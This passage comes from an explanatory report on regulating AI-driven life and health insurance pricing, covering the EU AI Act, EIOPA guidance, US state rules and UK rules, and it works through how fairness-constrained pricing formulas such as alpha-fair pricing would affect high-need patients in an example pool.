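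The rules can do more for someone whose costs the model predicts wrongly. If an error in a medical record leads an insurer to quote $20,000 to a person whose expected cost is $6,000, the insurer's duties to check data and explain decisions give that person a way to challenge the price.

### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers all industries, sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It classes systems that assess or price individuals' risk for life and health insurance as "high-risk", so insurers may use them only under strict conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the conditions to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's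 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards for complying with the law were not ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) lists the main duties: quality management, data governance, human oversight, testing, documentation, logs and monitoring. Insurers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. *Digital omnibus supporting innovation and consumer protection in the insurance sector*, from the insurers' federation Insurance Europe, suggests dropping this assessment because it overlaps with data protection law and most other private users of high-risk AI don't have to do it. The assessment is the duty most relevant to high-need patients, because an insurer might have to record that its prices could exclude people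 with certain illnesses, although it wouldn't have to lower those prices as a result.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example that closely matches the pool. A system predicts a risk group's yearly medical cost and adds expenses and a profit margin, and the insurer charges the result to every member of the group. For the 100, the premium would be at least $20,000. The Commission classes the system as high-risk. The law names financial exclusion as one of the dangers of badly designed or misused systems, but neither the law nor the guidelines set a maximum premium.

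Under the draft, the category is broad. It includes private long-term care insurance, sickness and accident insurance, and life insurance that repays a loan if the borrower dies. It also includes public insurers if they use AI to assess or price individuals' risk. AI that handles health insurance claims falls outside the category, even though an insurer that often refuses expensive claims may drive costly members away. AI that helps design life insurance products without assessing individuals is also excluded. An insurer could use it to find a combination of benefits that appeals mainly to healthy people, who would then sort themselves as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model.

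### Does regression count as AI?

Insurers and actuaries have mostly argued about which models the law covers. In April 2026, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, asked lawmakers to remove two common kinds of model, generalised linear models (GLMs) and generalised additive models (GAMs), from the high-risk category when people supervise them. GLMs are the standard form of regression in insurance, and GAMs let the effect of a factor such as age follow a curve.

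The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026) argues that these models are transparent, have been used by insurers for decades, and don't change unless recalibrated. It also argues that regulating them as high-risk AI would take supervisors' time away from newer systems that they understand less well. Hadjistyllis's July summary of the association's views, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), adds that an actuary's approval should count as human oversight.

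The Parliament and ministers adopted the amending law in June, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. EIOPA wrote to the Commission about the exclusion again in July (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026), which suggests that the amendment had not settled the question.

The actuaries have a good case if the danger is an opaque system that nobody can check. But opacity matters little to a high-need patient, because a regression with a separate factor for haemophilia can produce the same $20,000 premium as a neural network, and the insurer will find the regression easier to justify. An actuary's approval wouldn't help the patient much either, because actuaries check, among other things, that premiums cover expected claims, and a $20,000 premium does.

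### Fairness measures that a $20,000 premium can pass

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new requirements. It covers uses such as claims handling and fraud detection, but not AI pricing of life and health insurance, because it leaves out high-risk systems. Under the Opinion, insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias, keep records, and explain a decision in plain language to a customer who asks. They should also train models on complete and accurate data, which would tend to make predictions of high cost more reliable.

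EIOPA also warns insurers about proxies, which are facts they may use that reveal one they may not. Under the European guidance it cites, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not price on the driver's height or weight. A prescription for an expensive medicine is closer to engine power than to height or weight, because it predicts the cost directly.

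An annex lists ways to measure fairness. One is demographic parity, which, applied to premiums, requires two groups to pay the same on average. If women make up half of the pool's 900 healthy members and half of its 100 high-need members, charging everyone their own expected cost meets this requirement. Men and women both pay $3,800 on average, even though healthy members pay $2,000 and high-need members pay $20,000. Another measure, individual fairness, requires people with the same risk to pay the same premium, which still allows an insurer to charge all 100 high-need members $20,000.

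EIOPA notes that some group fairness measures can conflict with actuarial fairness, and tells insurers to choose the ones that suit their business. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) welcomes this. It also asks supervisors to consider a system's effect on access and financial inclusion when they decide how strict its controls should be. That could bring more scrutiny to a model that prices out sick people, but the note proposes no limit on what they pay.

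### American states and the federal government

In the United States, states regulate most insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to have a written AI governance programme, test their models, check outside suppliers and give regulators documents on request. The aim is to prevent "adverse consumer outcomes", which the bulletin defines as decisions that harm a consumer in a way that breaks insurance standards. So where the law lets a life insurer charge more for illness, an accurate surcharge does not count as an adverse outcome.

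Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, or algorithms that rely on it, to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The state first wrote detailed governance rules for life insurers and extended them to health and car insurers in October 2025.

Under the law, which protects disabled people, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair only if the difference is larger than the group's losses reasonably explain. If disabled customers' claims are twice the average, an insurer whose model sets their premiums at three times the average would have trouble meeting this test, but premiums at twice the average would probably be allowed.

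New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that asks insurers to check whether a model affects a protected group disproportionately. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate reason, and must then look for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. That search could help when two models are about equally accurate but one results in lower prices for disabled people. It can't remove a price difference that comes from the cost of their care, because any accurate model will reflect that cost.

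Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws in general. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a 1945 act generally protects state insurance law from federal laws that don't specifically concern insurance. The AI rules give high-need patients little protection against accurate pricing, so they would lose little such protection if a challenge succeeded. They would lose much more if Congress or the courts removed community rating.

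### The UK regulator's concern

As mentioned earlier, the Financial Conduct Authority worries that personalised pricing could shut out the riskiest people, which is close to the problem high-need members face. But it has not limited how finely insurers may price by risk. In 2025 it said that it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to offer fair value and avoid foreseeable harm. Fair value means a reasonable price for the benefits, so a $20,000 premium is arguably fair value for someone who expects $20,000 of treatment.

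A narrower British rule does address exclusion. Since 2021, travel insurers that refuse people because of a medical condition, or charge them much more for it, have had to direct them to a list of specialist insurers. This helps people find cover but doesn't make it cheaper.

*UK Financial Watchdog Delivers AI Warning as Meta Launches Adapted Muse* (Seers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator told technology and social media companies they could face action over AI agents that offer financial services. Such agents could still affect insurance pools, because an agent that searched for a better price every year would remove the inertia that keeps some healthy people from leaving.

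### Writing a limit into the pricing formula

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes limiting price differences directly. It divides the facts about a customer into ordinary rating factors, which insurers may use freely, and sensitive ones, whose effect on price the regulator wants to limit. People with the same ordinary factors form a risk class, and the lowest premium in each class must be at least a fraction α of the highest. α ranges from 0, which imposes no limit, to 1, which makes everyone in the class pay the same. The American three-to-one limit on pricing by age is a rule of this kind, with an α of one-third.

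Write pₖ for the share of the class in group k, μₖ for that group's expected cost and fₖ for its premium. The formula chooses the premiums that

minimise Σ pₖ(fₖ − μₖ)²

subject to lowest f ≥ α × highest f, and Σ pₖfₖ ≥ Σ pₖμₖ

The first line keeps premiums close to expected costs. The last condition requires each class's premiums to cover its own expected claims, so that the insurer stays solvent.

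Suppose health is the sensitive factor, the pool of 1,000 is one class and α is 0.5. If high-need members pay M, healthy members pay half of M, and the formula minimises

0.9(0.5M − 2,000)² + 0.1(M − 20,000)²

M comes to $8,923, so healthy members pay $4,462, which is more than the $3,800 they would pay if everyone paid the same. The insurer collects about $4.9 million for claims of $3.8 million. Healthy members pay $2.2 million more than their own claims. Half of that lowers premiums for high-need members, and the other half goes to the insurer.

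This happens because the formula prevents the insurer from collecting too little but doesn't stop it from collecting too much. It also treats a premium far below someone's expected cost as a large error, so it meets the limit partly by raising the healthy members' price. Zhang and colleagues recognise that low-risk people can end up paying more than the flat price, but show that with two price levels this can't happen if the low-risk share of the class is no more than 1/(1 + α), which is 67% here. The low-risk share of the pool is 90%, above that threshold, and high-need patients are usually a small minority. The framework also allows profit targets, which a regulator could use to make the insurer break even. The table compares the two versions.

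| α | Healthy member, original formula | High-need member, original formula | Healthy member, insurer breaks even | High-need member, insurer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.25 | $3,920 | $15,680 | $2,923 | $11,692 |
| 0.50 | $4,462 | $8,923 | $3,455 | $6,909 |
| 0.75 | $4,144 | $5,526 | $3,677 | $4,903 |
| 1.00 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 |

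When cover is voluntary, the break-even version can keep healthy people in a pool that they would leave under a single price. If they will pay up to $3,500, they leave a pool that charges everyone $3,800 but stay in one that charges them $3,455. High-need members then pay $6,909, instead of the $20,000 they would pay if the healthy members left. A mild limit can therefore help high-need members more than a strict one, provided every insurer has to follow it.

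The rule's effect depends on which factors count as sensitive. If the regulator protects only sex and race, diagnosis remains an ordinary factor, and the 100 form their own class. They must cover their own claims, so each pays $20,000 even if α is 1. In their health insurance test, Zhang and colleagues treated sex as the sensitive factor and left out the most extreme costs because insurers often pass such risks to reinsurers. Raising α to 0.8 barely increased the pricing error, probably because men's and women's expected costs were already close. That result is weak evidence of how a price limit would work for people who cost ten times as much as their neighbours.

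In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) try to balance accuracy against three kinds of fairness. They compare average premiums for men and women, the premiums of similar customers, and a woman's premium with what she would pay if she were a man. Their software searches for combinations of models that can't do better on one measure without doing worse on another, then picks a compromise. In their tests, boosted trees predicted claims more accurately than regression but produced larger disparities. None of the three fairness measures directly limits the gap between premiums for sick and healthy customers.

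*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) builds prices in steps that make the cross-subsidy easier to see. The insurer estimates a price for each person's risk, groups people into classes, and then adds surcharges to some classes and gives rebates to others. In the pool, a surcharge of $1,800 on each healthy member pays for a rebate of $16,200 to each high-need member. The framework counts any gap between a premium and the person's own risk price as "risk inadequacy", so a designer who tried only to minimise it would remove the rebate.

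### When rivals don't follow

Suppose one insurer adopts the break-even version with an α of 0.5 and its rivals don't. A rival can draw away the 900 healthy members by charging $2,000 instead of $3,455, and the insurer then has to raise the premium for the remaining 100 from $6,909 to $20,000. The limit applies only to the prices an insurer offers, so the insurer still complies if it quotes healthy applicants at least $10,000, even though none of them will accept.

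Boonen and colleagues note that equalising premiums between groups can make an insurer less competitive and encourage adverse selection, but they leave competition out of their model. Hansen and colleagues allow for a related problem by separating the population a regulator has in mind from an insurer's actual customers. Surcharges and rebates that balance across that population may not balance across those customers. If half of the healthy members have left, the surcharges raise $810,000 while the rebates still cost $1.62 million.

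If every insurer must use the same α, rivals can't undercut each other in this way, but each still gains $1,455 on a healthy member and loses $13,091 on a high-need one. Insurers would therefore have the same reasons to deter costly patients as under community rating. Boonen and colleagues give Ireland as an example of equal premiums in private health insurance. Ireland also relies on risk adjustment, and they warn that its equal premiums may not produce a fair market if risk adjustment fails.
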